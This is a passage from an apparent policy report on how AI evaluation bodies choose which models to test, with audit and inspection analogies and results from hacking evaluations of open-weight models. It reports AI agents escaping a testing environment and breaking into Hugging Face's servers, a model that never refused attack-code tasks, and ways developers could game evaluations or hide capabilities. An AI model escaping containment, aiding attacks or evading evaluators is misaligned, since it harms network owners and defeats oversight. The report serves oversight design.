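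The Canadian audit measured part of this loop. Among factories that had not completed the agency's risk questionnaire at the start of a year, 21.4 per cent of those inspected went on to complete it, compared with 10.0 per cent of the rest. Inspections may have prompted managers to fill in the form, or inspectors may have visited factories that were more likely to do so anyway. Either way, the agency learned less about the factories it didn't inspect.

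Information from outside should break the loop, but in Canada much of it never reached the risk model. Besides the missing complaints described earlier, 77.5 per cent of recall files were left out because they lacked the identifiers needed to match them to a factory, and another 13.2 per cent because of data entry errors. Staff have since added the missing identifiers by hand to five years of recall files.

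A similar loop can form around an AI model. If evaluators give a model a low score before release, they may never test it again, and a developer with little expertise may not test it either. CAISI noted that Z.ai published no results from cyber or safeguards benchmarks when it released GLM-5.2. Without outside tests, an evaluation body would have had no figures on those subjects. Once people run an open-weight model on their own computers, the developer can't see what they do with it and so has no record of incidents to report.

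The passage of time makes an old score less reliable even if the first test was correct. Suppose a low-scored model has a 3 per cent chance each month of becoming dangerous, perhaps because someone finds a better way to use it with hacking tools. The chance that it has become dangerous after n months is

1 − 0.97^n

That comes to 17 per cent after six months and 31 per cent after a year. If nobody retests the model, its score stays the same throughout.

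### The exemption for open-weight models

In August 2026, the American government appeared to be giving open-weight models low priority. Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett (2026), in *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models*, reported for POLITICO that the new framework for testing models' hacking abilities would not apply to these models. It would concentrate on the best models from American developers such as OpenAI and Anthropic. The information came from three anonymous sources. The White House had not yet published the framework, so outsiders couldn't check whether the final version contained the exemption.

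There are good arguments for focusing the framework on closed models. Open-weight models are less capable than the best closed ones, so a government with few evaluators could reasonably start with the closed ones. Early access also suits closed models better, because their developers can release them in stages. Many leading open-weight models come from Chinese companies, which are unlikely to volunteer for an American security review. CAISI can also download open-weight models after release and test them without permission, as it already does.

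The British and American results for Kimi K3, a Chinese model, show why the first argument is weaker than it looks. UK AISI and CAISI found the model well below the frontier. On a simulated corporate network of about 20 machines, where a complete attack takes 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours, Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with 28.5 for the most capable American models. On a separate test of writing attack code, it did not run code of its choice on the target, the most serious result, in any of the 41 tasks. The leading models did so in 20 tasks on average.

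But Kimi K3 completed all 32 steps in one of its ten attempts on the network, and its safeguards did not prevent it from trying. The evaluators concluded that it could attack small, weakly defended business networks on its own if someone directed it to and gave it initial access.

GLM-5.2, released a month earlier, reached step 11 on average in the same simulation and scored 24 per cent on the test of writing attack code, compared with 32 per cent for Kimi K3. CAISI judged GLM-5.2's hacking ability similar to that of Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February. In CAISI's separate safeguards tests, GLM-5.2 refused most openly malicious requests but never refused any of ten tasks that involved developing attack code.

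So the best open-weight model improved by six steps in about a month and was still far behind the frontier. A model's rank depends on its competitors, while the damage it can do depends on its own abilities and the strength of its targets. If every developer's models improve at the same speed, an open-weight model can go from harmless to dangerous without moving up the ranking, and a rule that selects only the top few models will never pick it.

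An attacker can make up for a weaker model by trying more networks. Suppose Kimi K3 has a 10 per cent chance of breaking into each weakly defended network. An attacker who tries 22 of them has a 90 per cent chance of getting into at least one. The best closed model tested completed the simulation in seven of ten attempts, and at that rate the attacker would need to try only two networks for about the same chance. The better model saves a lot of computing, but an attacker who can run the weaker one cheaply may not need it.

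That calculation rests on only ten attempts, which are too few to measure a success rate well. The true rate could plausibly be anywhere from below 1 per cent to about 45 per cent. The simulated network also had no defenders, no penalty for setting off alarms, and a route that its designers had deliberately left open. Real networks may be much harder to break into, and a series of failed attempts could alert their owners.

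The best argument for the exemption is that tests of closed models can give early warning. If companies and utilities act on that warning, an open-weight model released months later may have little left to attack. This could work for a large bank with a security team, but it will work less well for small businesses that install updates late or not at all, whose networks are the kind Kimi K3 seems able to attack.

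The exemption also makes more sense for a Chinese company that plans to publish its weights regardless than for an American company that plans to publish a very capable model. An American review has little influence over the Chinese company, but the American company could take part in the review and keep the weights private if the result was bad.

Early testing of open-weight models is also feasible. The two institutes published their results for Kimi K3 four days before the date by which its developer, Moonshot AI, planned to release the weights. A better rule would exempt an open-weight model only if a quick test showed that its ability was below a fixed level, whatever its rank.

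### Ways to check low-scored models

An evaluation body can reduce the danger of neglect in several ways, some of which take much more evaluator time than others. Suppose the body with 180 evaluator-weeks a year has 100 low-scored models to watch in one risk area. As before, a light check takes one evaluator-week and a deep evaluation takes six. Assume that running a standard set of automated tests, without a full report, takes a tenth of an evaluator-week per model.

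| Remedy | What the body does | Evaluator-weeks a year | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum evaluation for all | A light check of every model once a year | 100 | Takes more than half the body's time |
| Expiry dates | A new light check every six months for the 30 models still in wide use | 60 | Ignores dangerous models with few users |
| Automated screening | The same automated tests on every model twice a year | 20 | Misses abilities that the tests don't measure |
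| Sweep by type | Light checks of 12 biology models and deep evaluations of two | 24 | Finds nothing outside the chosen type |

A minimum evaluation for every model is the easiest remedy to explain to the public, and it directly breaks the loop. But Canada had a similar rule for factories, and nearly half of those the inspector general visited had never been inspected. A minimum that the body can't staff is worse than a modest one that it can, because outsiders will assume the checks have been done. The body should publish how many of these evaluations it completes.

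Expiry dates require no extra work until a score expires. In the earlier example of a 3 per cent monthly risk, a body that wanted to keep the chance of an unnoticed change below 10 per cent would let low scores expire after three months. A score could also expire early after events such as the release of the weights or the addition of new tools. If a score expires and the body has no time to retest, it should change the label to "unknown" so that the developer can no longer present the old result as current.

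Evaluators can use automated screening to decide which models to examine more closely, provided that the threshold is a fixed level of ability and not a rank. Screening doesn't identify what is wrong with a model, and it will miss some dangerous models, particularly specialised ones. It also doesn't measure how well a company guards its weights.

In a sweep, evaluators examine every model of one type for one hazard. Sweeps are the best way to find risks that add up across models, because evaluators can see whether many small models share a weakness. The subject should usually be something that has long scored low, as plant-based foods had in Canada. But sweeps can narrow inspectors' attention too much. When the Health and Safety Executive organised its inspections by topic, some inspectors felt unable to act on other dangers they saw. AI evaluators on a sweep should be allowed to follow up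 any other serious hazard they find.

These remedies work better together. The body could screen all 100 models twice a year, give light checks to the ten that look most capable and carry out one sweep. That would take 54 evaluator-weeks, or 30 per cent of its time. It could set aside a few more weeks for random evaluations, which can reveal errors in the screening.

Low-scored developers need a different check, because no automated test can measure a company's security or honesty. Some American states have small polluters certify their own compliance, then send inspectors to visit some of them, chosen partly at random. Black and Baldwin report that this combination improved compliance in several states. An evaluation body could ask each low-scored developer for a short yearly declaration covering its largest training run, its internal models and any incidents, then verify a few of the answers.

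Outside auditors could do some of that verification. England's Environment Agency used to inspect certain pig and poultry farms twice a year. Under a scheme that began in 2010, it visited them once every three years and relied on yearly inspections by companies that already checked farms for supermarkets. The Agency received the results and decided whether a farm still qualified as low-risk. Independent AI evaluators could play a similar role if the evaluation body chose them and sometimes repeated their work. Developers with something to hide would have a reason to pick less thorough auditors if they could choose their own.

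## Random evaluations and outside reports as checks on the score

To find out which low scores are wrong, an evaluation body needs evidence that doesn't depend on the score. It can evaluate models and developers chosen at random, whatever their scores, and it can follow up reports from people who have seen a model or a developer do something dangerous.

### Random audits at the US tax authority

The Internal Revenue Service (IRS), the US tax authority, has long chosen some of its audits at random. *Integrating Reward Maximization and Population Estimation* (Henderson, Chugg and colleagues, 2022) describes its two separate kinds of audit. For operational audits, the IRS selects tax returns that look wrong and checks only the suspicious items. For research audits, it draws a random sample within each of several groups, such as income bands, and checks those returns almost line by line. Research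 audits made up about 2 per cent of audited returns for tax year 2014, according to *Measuring and Mitigating Racial Disparities in Tax Audits* (Elzayn, Smith and colleagues, 2024).

The IRS uses the random audits to estimate the tax gap, the difference between the tax people owe and the tax they pay on time. It also uses them to build the Discriminant Function System, a risk score that ranks returns by how likely an audit is to change the tax bill significantly. It excludes operational audit results from the data for this score. This is a strict answer to the selective labels problem, because the IRS fits the score only to returns that no score had picked.

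Random audits are expensive, and agencies short of money tend to cut them. The IRS drew about 45,000 returns for tax year 2001, 14,200 for 2015 and 3,400 for 2016, according to *Tax Gap* (2024) by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress. The IRS now expects to keep the sample at 4,000 under a redesigned programme, which draws 1,500 returns at random from the whole population and picks the other 2,500 because a model predicts a large change in tax. IRS officials told GAO that the smaller sample would make the estimate of the tax gap less certain. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that the research division that produces the estimate has since lost 63 employees who worked at least part-time on AI.

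An evaluation body should expect similar pressure. Most random evaluations will find nothing serious, so a manager who needs staff for an urgent case will be tempted to take them from that work. The body should protect staff time for random evaluations from emergencies, as it does for the rest of its planned work. It would also have to work much faster than the IRS, which published its estimate for 2014–16 in October 2022, because a sampled AI model would be long out of use after such a delay.

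### What random audits revealed about the targeting

Elzayn and colleagues used nearly 72,000 random audits to study whom the IRS was targeting. The IRS doesn't record race, so they estimated it from taxpayers' names and neighbourhoods. They found that the IRS audited Black taxpayers at 2.9 to 4.7 times the rate of other taxpayers. Much of the gap arose among people claiming the Earned Income Tax Credit, a tax benefit for low-paid workers.

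Elzayn and colleagues could explain the gap only by using the random audits, which showed the errors people make whether or not the IRS suspects them. They treated the randomly audited claimants as a small population and simulated different ways of choosing whom to audit, keeping the overall audit rate at its actual 1.45 per cent.

| How the IRS chooses among claimants | Black claimants audited | Other claimants audited | Average underreported tax per return chosen |
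|---|---|---|---|
| Actual selection | 3.00% | 1.04% | Not estimated |
| Simulation: highest predicted overclaims of credits | 2.84% | 1.09% | $5,952 |
| Simulation: highest predicted underreporting of any kind | 0.45% | 1.71% | $10,164 |

The IRS's actual selection closely resembles the simulation that looks for overclaimed credits. Public documents describe finding overclaimed credits as the aim of its main audit programme for these claimants. The largest underreporting came from people who hid business income, and they were disproportionately not Black. Errors about which children a taxpayer could claim affected the credits more. If the IRS had looked for underreported tax of any kind, it would have found more money and reversed the racial gap. Each audit would also have cost more, because business income takes longer to check than a claimed child.

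An agency can have a score that predicts its target well and still inspect the wrong people, because it chose the wrong target. An evaluation body that scores models by hacking ability could make this mistake without noticing, since every evaluation it chose by score would be about hacking. It should therefore test randomly drawn models for all the hazards it covers. It could also use the random draw to compare how often it examines equally dangerous models from different countries, or from large and small companies.

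### Finding faults and measuring them together

Running random audits separately from targeted ones sacrifices revenue, because random audits recover little money. Henderson and colleagues, who worked with IRS staff, designed a method called Adaptive Bin Sampling that combines the two. A model predicts how much tax an audit of each return would recover, and the method groups returns with similar predictions into bins. It then picks a bin at random, favoring bins with higher predictions, and draws a random return from that bin.

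The IRS knows each return's chance of selection in the lottery, so it can correct for having favoured the risky ones by dividing each result by that chance. A return with a one in ten chance counts ten times, because it also represents nine others that the IRS could have drawn instead.

The researchers tested the method on the random audits from 2006 to 2014, letting it choose 600 of more than 10,000 returns each year. The table compares one version of the method with choosing the returns with the highest predictions and with choosing entirely at random.

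| Method | Tax recovered | Audits that found almost nothing | Average error in the population estimate | Standard deviation of the error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest predictions first | $43.6 million | 36.5% | 16.4% | 8.8% |
| Adaptive Bin Sampling | $40.5 million | 38.3% | 0.6% | 24.5% |
| Random | $12.7 million | 53.1% | 1.5% | 14.7% |

Auditing the cases with the highest predictions recovered the most money but gave an estimate that was consistently wrong. Bin sampling recovered 7 per cent less, a difference that may be due to chance, and its estimate was right on average, though any single estimate could easily be off by a quarter. In another version of the test, choosing a tenth of the audits at random reduced the average error from 16.4 to 6.1 per cent.

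An evaluation body could use the same correction with far fewer subjects. Suppose it has 10 high-scored and 40 low-scored models, and draws 5 of the first group and 4 of the second. It finds serious faults in 3 of the high-scored models and 1 of the low-scored ones. Each high-scored model it tested represents 2 models, and each low-scored one represents 10, so it estimates that 3 × 2 + 1 × 10 = 16 of the 50 models have serious faults. If the draw had missed the faulty low-scored model, the estimate would have been 6. The method is unbiased, but with so few draws it is of little use for estimating a total.

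### What ten random evaluations can show

Suppose 2 of the 40 low-scored models have a serious fault, and the body draws 10 of the 40 for a deep evaluation. The first faulty model escapes the draw with a probability of 30/40. If it does, the second escapes with a probability of 29/39. The chance of missing both is

30/40 × 29/39 = 0.56

So the body has a 44 per cent chance of drawing at least one of them, and more often than not it would complete ten evaluations and find nothing wrong.

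Finding no faults in a random sample of models is weak evidence that the rest are safe. If a share p of a large population is faulty, ten random draws miss every faulty model with a probability of (1 − p)^10. That probability falls to 5 per cent when p is about 26 per cent. After ten clean evaluations, the body can say with 95 per cent confidence only that no more than about a quarter of the models are faulty. On the list of 40, it couldn't rule out nine faulty models at that confidence level.

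Ten deep evaluations in one risk area would also take 60 evaluator-weeks, a third of the year's capacity in the earlier example. To bring the limit below 5 per cent, the body would need 59 clean evaluations. These would take 354 evaluator-weeks, or about two years of work by all four teams.

Ten draws are much better at exposing a badly wrong score. The table gives the chance of finding at least one faulty model in a large population, first with a perfect test and then with one that catches half the faults.

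| True share of low-scored models that are faulty | Perfect test | Test that catches half |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 10% | 5% |
| 5% | 40% | 22% |
| 10% | 65% | 40% |
| 30% | 97% | 80% |

If all low-scored Canadian food factories were like the 54 that the inspector general visited, ten random visits would almost certainly have found some that broke the rules, but would have had only a 44 per cent chance of finding a critical problem.

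A random draw can also mislead if some developers refuse access. A body that replaces each refused model with the next one on the list ends up with a sample of cooperative developers, and its clean results apply only to them. It should instead record each refusal as a missing result and report the total.

### When the test misses faults

Even when cases are chosen perfectly at random, the results depend on what examiners notice. Some IRS examiners find much more than others on similar returns, and the IRS uses these differences to estimate how much the whole group missed. GAO reports that this adjustment raised the estimate of individuals' underreported tax from $145 billion to $278 billion a year. By that estimate, examiners found only about half of the underreported tax, even though these were research audits, the most thorough the IRS does.

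If AI evaluators also caught half of the faults, the chance of detecting at least one of the two faulty models among the 40 would fall from 44 to 24 per cent. Ten clean evaluations of a large population would be consistent with a true fault rate of up to 52 per cent, twice the earlier figure. A body that doesn't know what share of faults its tests miss can't put an upper limit on the fault rate.

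An evaluation body can estimate how many faults its teams miss by giving one model to two of them, whereas the IRS can't check its adjustment by auditing the same taxpayer twice. Suppose the first team finds six faults and the second finds five, including three of the first team's six. The second team found half of the first team's faults, which suggests that its five faults are half of the total. The model would then have about ten faults, two of which neither team found.

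This calculation assumes that the teams work independently and that every fault is equally easy to find. If both teams lack the skill to find a certain kind of fault, the estimate will be too low. The IRS found signs of this problem when specialists in very wealthy taxpayers reviewed the same returns as its usual research examiners and generally identified different issues. An evaluation body could ask outside biologists or hackers to repeat some of its random evaluations.

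For the price of ten deep evaluations, the body could give light checks to 60 randomly chosen models. Even if the light checks caught only half of the faults, 60 clean results would put an upper limit of about 10 per cent on the true rate, compared with 26 per cent for ten clean results from perfect deep evaluations. But the light checks might catch half of the hacking faults and none of the biological ones, so the body would still need to do deep evaluations of a few models that passed, also chosen at random.

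A small body can use random evaluations to discover that its score is badly wrong and to find kinds of fault it hadn't thought to look for. Finding one serious fault in a low-scored model is very useful, even though it reveals little about the overall rate, because evaluators can try to identify which input made the score too low and look for other models with the same profile. The body can't use ten draws to show that low-scored models are safe or to measure a danger that affects 1 model in 100. Several institutes could learn more by combining their results. If five of them each drew ten models from the same list without repeating any, 50 clean results from a perfect test would put an upper limit of about 6 per cent on the true rate.

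### Reports of incidents and concerns

Random evaluations are a poor way to find a rare fault, but somebody may already have noticed it. Users see how a model behaves in ordinary work, and the victims of an attack may be able to trace it to an AI agent. Employees know about models that their company hasn't released. In the earlier example, the company used model D internally, so only its staff could have told an evaluation body that the model existed.

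Some laws now give these people a way to report. Under the EU's AI Act, developers of models with systemic risk must report serious incidents to the AI Office. The Act also lets a scientific panel of independent experts send the Office a "qualified alert" if it suspects that a general-purpose model poses a concrete risk at EU level or belongs in the systemic-risk category. The panel must give the facts and its reasons, and the Office may then evaluate the model. These alerts are a useful check on a score because they let people who had no part in the scoring ask for an evaluation.

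California's SB 53 requires frontier developers to report critical safety incidents to the state's emergency services office, normally within 15 days. The office must also give the public a way to report them. The law protects employees who work on these risks if they take a serious concern to the state attorney general, a federal authority or a responsible person in the company, but it does not list private evaluation bodies among those recipients.

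Evaluators should usually check a report before using it to change a score, since the number of reports depends partly on a model's popularity. They can often do this quickly by putting the same request to the same model. For a report about a developer's conduct, such as weak security or a hidden incident, they would need documents or interviews instead.

### A simulation of how to handle reports

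An evaluation body may receive more reports than it can follow up. Cebrian, Gómez and Fernández Llorca (2025), in *Supervision policies can shape long-term risk management in general-purpose AI models*, note that an OECD monitor counted about 20 AI incidents and hazards a month in 2018 and more than 500 a month by late 2023. They built a simulation to compare ways of choosing among reports. Two of the three work at the European Commission's research centre but don't speak for the Commission.

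In the simulation, ordinary users send an average of 25 reports a month, organised public testing exercises send 12 and experts send 5. Each report has a cost, a potential damage d and an accessibility a, which runs from 0 to 1 and measures how easily someone could run into the problem or exploit it. The priority of a report is

p = log(1 + a × d)

A fairly accessible problem with a = 0.7 and d = 100 gets a priority of 4.3. A less accessible but more damaging one, with a = 0.3 and d = 500, gets 5.0.

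The supervisor can handle half of the work that arrives in an average month. The researchers compared four policies, running each 100 times over 15 simulated months and using the first three months to set the capacity. One policy takes reports in order of arrival, another takes them at random, a third takes those with the highest priority, and the last also gives credit for covering different types of risk. The final column of the table shows the mean damage divided by the mean cost.

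| Policy | Mean potential damage of the reports handled | Mean cost | Damage per unit of cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Priority | 559 | 11.2 | 50 |
| Priority with diversity | 458 | 9.7 | 47 |
| Random | 205 | 8.2 | 25 |
| First come, first served | 181 | 8.6 | 21 |

Adding diversity reduces the mean potential damage per report by 18 per cent, but the diverse policy also chooses reports that take less work, so it can handle more of them. For the same amount of work, it covers only about 5 per cent less potential damage.

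Much of this follows from the simulation's inputs. A policy that selects partly on damage will handle more damaging reports than one that ignores it. It also favours experts, because the researchers set the scale of damage five times as high for experts' reports as for users'. The researchers also assumed that experts never report privacy problems and that ordinary users never report security flaws. Different assumptions would change the exact gaps between the policies.

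The researchers then added feedback to the simulation, so that members of a group report more when the supervisor handles a larger share of their reports than they expect, and less when the supervisor handles a smaller share. Under the priority policy, experts gradually become more willing to report, while ordinary users and participants in public exercises become less willing. Risks that experts report, such as security flaws, become rarer, but problems that only users report come back. The researchers assumed that people respond this way, so the simulation shows where such a response would lead but not whether it happens or how strong it is.

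They also tried the method on about a million real ChatGPT conversations, 152,296 of which software had marked as toxic. The priority policy again dealt with the highest-ranked cases first. They calculated damage from how toxic the language was and accessibility from the number of turns in the conversation. A polite conversation about making a pathogen would therefore score low on damage, so this test provides little evidence about the reports that worry evaluation bodies most.

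The priority formula has another weakness for extreme risks. Cebrian and colleagues' policy chooses the set of reports with the highest total priority that fits the month's capacity. With a = 0.3, a report with a damage of 50,000 has a priority of 9.6. Two reports with a damage of 500 each total 10.0, so the policy would choose them over the catastrophic one if they take no more capacity to handle. An evaluation body should examine any credible report of a catastrophic danger first, and use a formula only for the rest.

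An evaluation body could also investigate some of the reports it ranks low, chosen at random. If it reserved 18 evaluator-weeks a year for reports, a tenth of its capacity, it might spend 12 on the most serious reports and 6 on a random selection of the others. This would test its ranking of reports, just as random evaluations test its ranking of models. Ordinary users would also know that somebody might read what they send, which could weaken the feedback shown in the simulation, if that feedback exists in practice.

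### How reports fail

Anyone with a language model can now write hundreds of plausible complaints in an hour. A large number of reports may also come from a campaign against one company, or from users who all saw the same post. Evaluators should group reports that describe the same fault and judge each group by its evidence rather than the number of reports. They also need to limit the time they spend on reports, or anyone who sent enough of them could decide what the body examines.

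Competitors have the skill to find real faults in a model and a commercial reason to exaggerate them, so the evaluation body should check their reports rather than discard them. It can ask for the exact requests and outputs, repeat the test, and run the same test on the competitor's own models. Testing those models would discourage companies from reporting weaknesses they share and keep them from directing all the scrutiny at their competitors.

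Employees face a different problem, because they may lose their jobs. A dispute at OpenAI in October 2026 shows how hard it is for outsiders to judge such cases. In July, the company disclosed that a swarm of its AI agents had escaped from a testing environment and broken into the servers of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. OpenAI brought in METR to investigate, and METR published a detailed report in late August. In early October, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni.

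OpenAI said the three researchers had committed a "breach of trust". CBS News' *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"* (2026) quotes its statement that a thorough investigation had found violations of "clear policies on handling sensitive information". OpenAI also said the dismissals had nothing to do with safety concerns or speaking out. It did not say publicly what information they had mishandled.

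The researchers gave a different account, according to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). Korbak said OpenAI told him he was fired for how he communicated with METR but gave no details. He said talking to METR was his job. Balesni had been working with other companies to make sure AI models can still be monitored. The researchers' letter said he had carefully removed sensitive details before sharing material. He believed OpenAI had fired all three for putting safety ahead of the company's near-term interests. The letter also said the researchers feared that OpenAI's communications about the dismissals had discouraged staff from disagreeing openly about safety.

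The public evidence doesn't settle which account is right. A developer has good reasons to control some information, including details that would help an attacker, and an employee could break a reasonable rule while doing useful safety work. But colleagues who can't tell what the three did wrong may decide it's safest to tell evaluators as little as possible. Nobody has shown that this happened at OpenAI, and it would be hard to show because evaluators can't count the reports that people decide not to make.

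An evaluation body can reduce the risk by agreeing with the developer in writing, before any investigation starts, on what staff may tell the body and how they should handle sensitive material. Employees could then use the agreement to show what they were allowed to share, and the developer could refer to it if someone broke it. The body shouldn't treat a fall in reports from a developer as a sign that it has become safer.

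An evaluation body could also interview a developer's staff in private and choose some of them at random. If evaluators meet only people who have asked to talk, a manager who learns of a meeting knows who complained. If they instead interview 12 randomly chosen members of a safety team every year, along with anyone who has privately asked to talk, the manager can't tell from a meeting who complained.

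## How developers and governments influence the selection

A developer that knows how an evaluation body selects models can change what it builds, when it releases a model, or which version it hands over. A government can influence which models the body tests and whether anyone sees the results.

### Pollution on unwatched days

American air monitoring provides some of the clearest evidence of how people respond to a known inspection rule. The EPA uses monitoring stations to judge whether each county's air is clean enough. Measuring fine particles daily cost about $41,000 a year per station, so the agency let many stations measure only once every six days, for about $21,000. It published the measurement dates a year ahead.

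Zou (2021), in *Unwatched Pollution*, used satellite data from 2001 to 2013 to compare monitored days with the other five days in each six-day cycle. The air around these stations contained 1.6 per cent less particle pollution on monitored days. The gap exceeded 7 per cent when a county's recent pollution was close to the legal limit, almost vanished when the same county's air had recently been good, and disappeared when a station closed. The most plausible explanation is the desire to avoid a bad reading, since nothing else is likely to follow a six-day cycle.

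Local officials may have helped. A county that fails the standard faces stricter rules for its factories and can lose federal approval for road projects. On days when the monitors were running, officials across 346 cities and metropolitan areas were 10 per cent more likely to issue public warnings asking people to pollute less.

A later report by the EPA's own Office of Inspector General, *Evaluation of the EPA's Oversight of State and Local Ambient Air Monitoring* (2025), found a similar pattern. Fine particle pollution was about 9 per cent higher on unmonitored days around stations that measured every third day, and 4 per cent higher around daily stations when they were out of service. Breakdowns could explain some of those outages, but local agencies can also switch a station off when they expect bad air. Mu, Rubin and Zou (2021), in *What's Missing in Environmental (Self-)Monitoring*,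 designed a way to detect this by comparing gaps in the data with local governments' own pollution warnings.

The inspector general did not accuse any particular site of cheating. It recommended that the EPA restrict access to the schedule and regularly compare the stations' readings with other measurements, and the EPA agreed to both.

A factory that knows the six-day schedule needs to be careful on only 61 days a year. If the agency instead gave each day a one in six chance of being measured and kept the draw secret, a factory with ten very dirty days would have an 84 per cent chance of being measured on at least one of them:

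1 − (5/6)^10 = 0.84

The agency would take about as many measurements as before. It preferred a fixed cycle partly because a random schedule would have been harder to administer.

### How AI developers could respond

Developers may plan training runs to stay just below a compute threshold. An evaluation body that collects yearly declarations could look for this by counting the models just below and just above the threshold. If there were 14 just below and only three just above, engineering alone would probably not explain the difference, and the body could add some of the 14 to its list for scrutiny.

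A developer could avoid scrutiny by releasing a model while evaluators are busy with a competitor's, or by adding powerful tools soon after an evaluation ends. Evaluators can make this timing less useful by running unannounced tests and by having low scores expire when a model changes.

A developer could give evaluators a version of its model with stricter safeguards than customers will get. This can happen without any intent to deceive, for example if the company later relaxes its safeguards because customers complain about too many refusals. Either way, the evaluation results describe a version that customers don't use.

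An evaluation body can check for such differences as Zou did with satellites, by using a measurement that the developer doesn't control. After release, it can open an ordinary customer account and repeat some of its tests. Suppose the version supplied for testing refused 95 of 100 harmful requests and the public version refuses 80. Chance would rarely produce a gap that large, so the body should ask what changed. If a standard set of automated tests takes a tenth of an evaluator-week, as in the earlier example, checking 20 models would take two evaluator-weeks.

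### Publishing or hiding the criteria

The inspector general wanted the EPA to restrict access to the monitoring dates, but the pollution limits stayed public. Evaluators could similarly withhold the test questions, the date of an unannounced check and the result of a random draw, which developers don't need and which would make it easier for them to prepare a misleading performance. Developers do need to know which models are eligible, what raises a score, who makes the decision and how to challenge it.

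It is harder to decide whether to publish the exact cut-off. Developers can easily stay below a published compute threshold, but a developer that doesn't know the threshold can't notify anyone that it expects to cross it. Publishing a capability threshold carries less risk, because a developer that wants a lower result must either make a weaker model or hide what the model can do. An evaluation body can investigate whether a developer is hiding capabilities.

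The American framework for testing models' hacking abilities has remained much more secret. *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) reports that the White House previewed it in August 2026 with a selected group of technology companies and generally left out smaller and open-source developers. In September, more than 25 organisations from the left and right asked for the framework to be published, arguing that secrecy strengthens the position of the biggest companies.

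Protect Democracy, a non-profit organisation, sued for the documents under the Freedom of Information Act. It received 132 pages, but officials had blacked out nearly everything informative, according to *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed* (Marcus, 2026). The organisation's lead lawyer, Deana El-Mallawany, told Marcus that criteria known only to a few powerful people invite corruption, political abuse and mistakes that outsiders could have caught. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reports that the Office of the National Cyber Director, a White House office, later refused to hand over key documents, although the administration had reached an agreement with the organisation in September.

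Secrecy can make evasion harder only if the companies that might evade the rules don't know them. The White House showed its framework to large technology companies, which are the most likely to build models it covers. Those companies may not have seen the classified benchmark, and it is sensible to hide the benchmark from attackers and foreign governments. But keeping the rest of the framework secret mainly disadvantages small developers and outside researchers. Small developers can't tell whether a new model would be covered or prepare for a review, and researchers can't check the framework for mistakes.

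The government could publish the eligibility rules, the steps of the review and the grounds for appeal while keeping the benchmark classified. If some details must stay private, it should give the same briefing to every developer the rules might cover.

### The cost of cooperating

When access is voluntary, a developer that grants it can face more scrutiny than one that refuses. For example, two companies might each have a model with ten serious faults. The first gives evaluators full access, and they find and publish five. The second refuses, so its public record shows none. An evaluation body that scored companies by known faults would rank the first as riskier and examine it again, although the two models are equally faulty. The body can reduce this unfairness by publishing refusals and giving credit for faults that a developer fixes on time.

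Governments can also restrict evaluators' access to models whose developers are willing to cooperate. On 22 September 2026, Anthropic launched Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI launched GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. Kelly reports, citing Politico, that the Office of the National Cyber Director had asked both companies not to share the models with the UK AI Security Institute until American authorities had tested them. A senior US official said that "they're American companies" and that "this has been our policy with every new frontier model that comes out".

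In 2024, by contrast, the two countries' institutes had tested American models together before release. The request didn't stop all British work on American models, as the September evaluation of GPT-6 Astra shows. The US government had dropped the request by 11 October, but the British institute had already missed the chance to test the September models before launch. Even if companies later supply versions with the safeguards switched off, evaluators can no longer advise them to delay the release.

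A government may have a security reason to see a dangerous model before any foreign body does, but then nobody can check its conclusions before release. If American testers miss a fault, a British team working at the same time might find it while the developer can still hold the model back.

### Political pressure on risk decisions

Research on American toxic waste clean-ups suggests that politics can affect decisions about risk. Under the Superfund programme, the federal government decides how thoroughly to clean contaminated sites. In *Are Risk Regulators Rational?*, Viscusi and Hamilton studied decisions at 130 sites and found that political factors and common errors in judging risk largely explained the risk levels regulators aimed for. Politics also affected how much regulators were willing to spend to prevent each case of cancer, especially in the least efficient clean-ups.

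The errors included anchoring, or staying too close to an initial figure, and overrating dangers that come easily to mind. The regulators also did not distinguish risks to people who lived near a site from risks to people who might live there in the future. Evaluators could make a similar mistake by treating a harm that a model is already causing as no more urgent than one that would require several future developments. Both may deserve attention, but evaluators should record them separately in the score.

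The Superfund decisions were about how much to clean up, not which sites to inspect, so they are only indirect evidence about selection. They do show that politics can influence a decision even when it follows a formal risk assessment.

### The restrictions on CAISI

In June 2026, the White House reportedly told CAISI to stop publishing its evaluations while the government implemented the president's June order on AI. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* attributes this to a Wall Street Journal article based on unnamed sources. Senator Ted Budd, a Republican, wrote to the two White House officials concerned, asking them to let CAISI publish as much of its research as possible. His letter, in *Budd Calls for CAISI to Resume Publishing Research on Frontier AI Models* (Office of Senator Ted Budd, 2026), also refers to "reports" of the instruction, so it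 doesn't independently confirm it.

Yet CAISI published its evaluation of GLM-5.2 on 17 July and the joint assessment of Kimi K3 six days later, both before the White House finished its framework. Officials may have lifted the pause early or made exceptions for Chinese models. Such exceptions would fit both the July evaluations and the later entry on GLM-5.3. The evaluation of GLM-5.2 is dated nine days before its publication, and the delay could have been due to a wait for approval or ordinary editing.

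ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press article from November, reports that the centre has stopped publishing its research and that Congress began asking why in August. The entry on GLM-5.3, a model released on 14 August, suggests that the centre was still publishing some research that month. Publication probably became irregular and subject to approval, and later stopped. If officials did approve only reports on Chinese models, the public record would be skewed even if every result in it were correct.

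The centre was also poorly placed to resist pressure. ABC News reports that its director was fired in April within days of being hired. The administration had dropped its plan to appoint a former Anthropic researcher (Mitchell, 2026, *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher*). The next director, Chris Fall, resigned in July after three months, and Collins found no public explanation (2026, *Trump's head of AI safety agency just resigned*). The head of NIST has since run the centre as acting director.

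Reuters reports that around April the commerce secretary invited two White House officials, including the National Cyber Director, to help manage the centre. The cyber director's office also made the request about British testing and withheld the framework documents. One office therefore has influence over the American testers, their foreign counterparts' access and what the public learns.

ABC News reports that some people think closer ties to the White House could bring the centre more prominence and money, while critics fear that officials could change or suppress its findings to suit the technology industry. Both could happen, because a better-funded centre could run more tests and still have less freedom to choose them or publish the results.

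### The dispute over Chinese models

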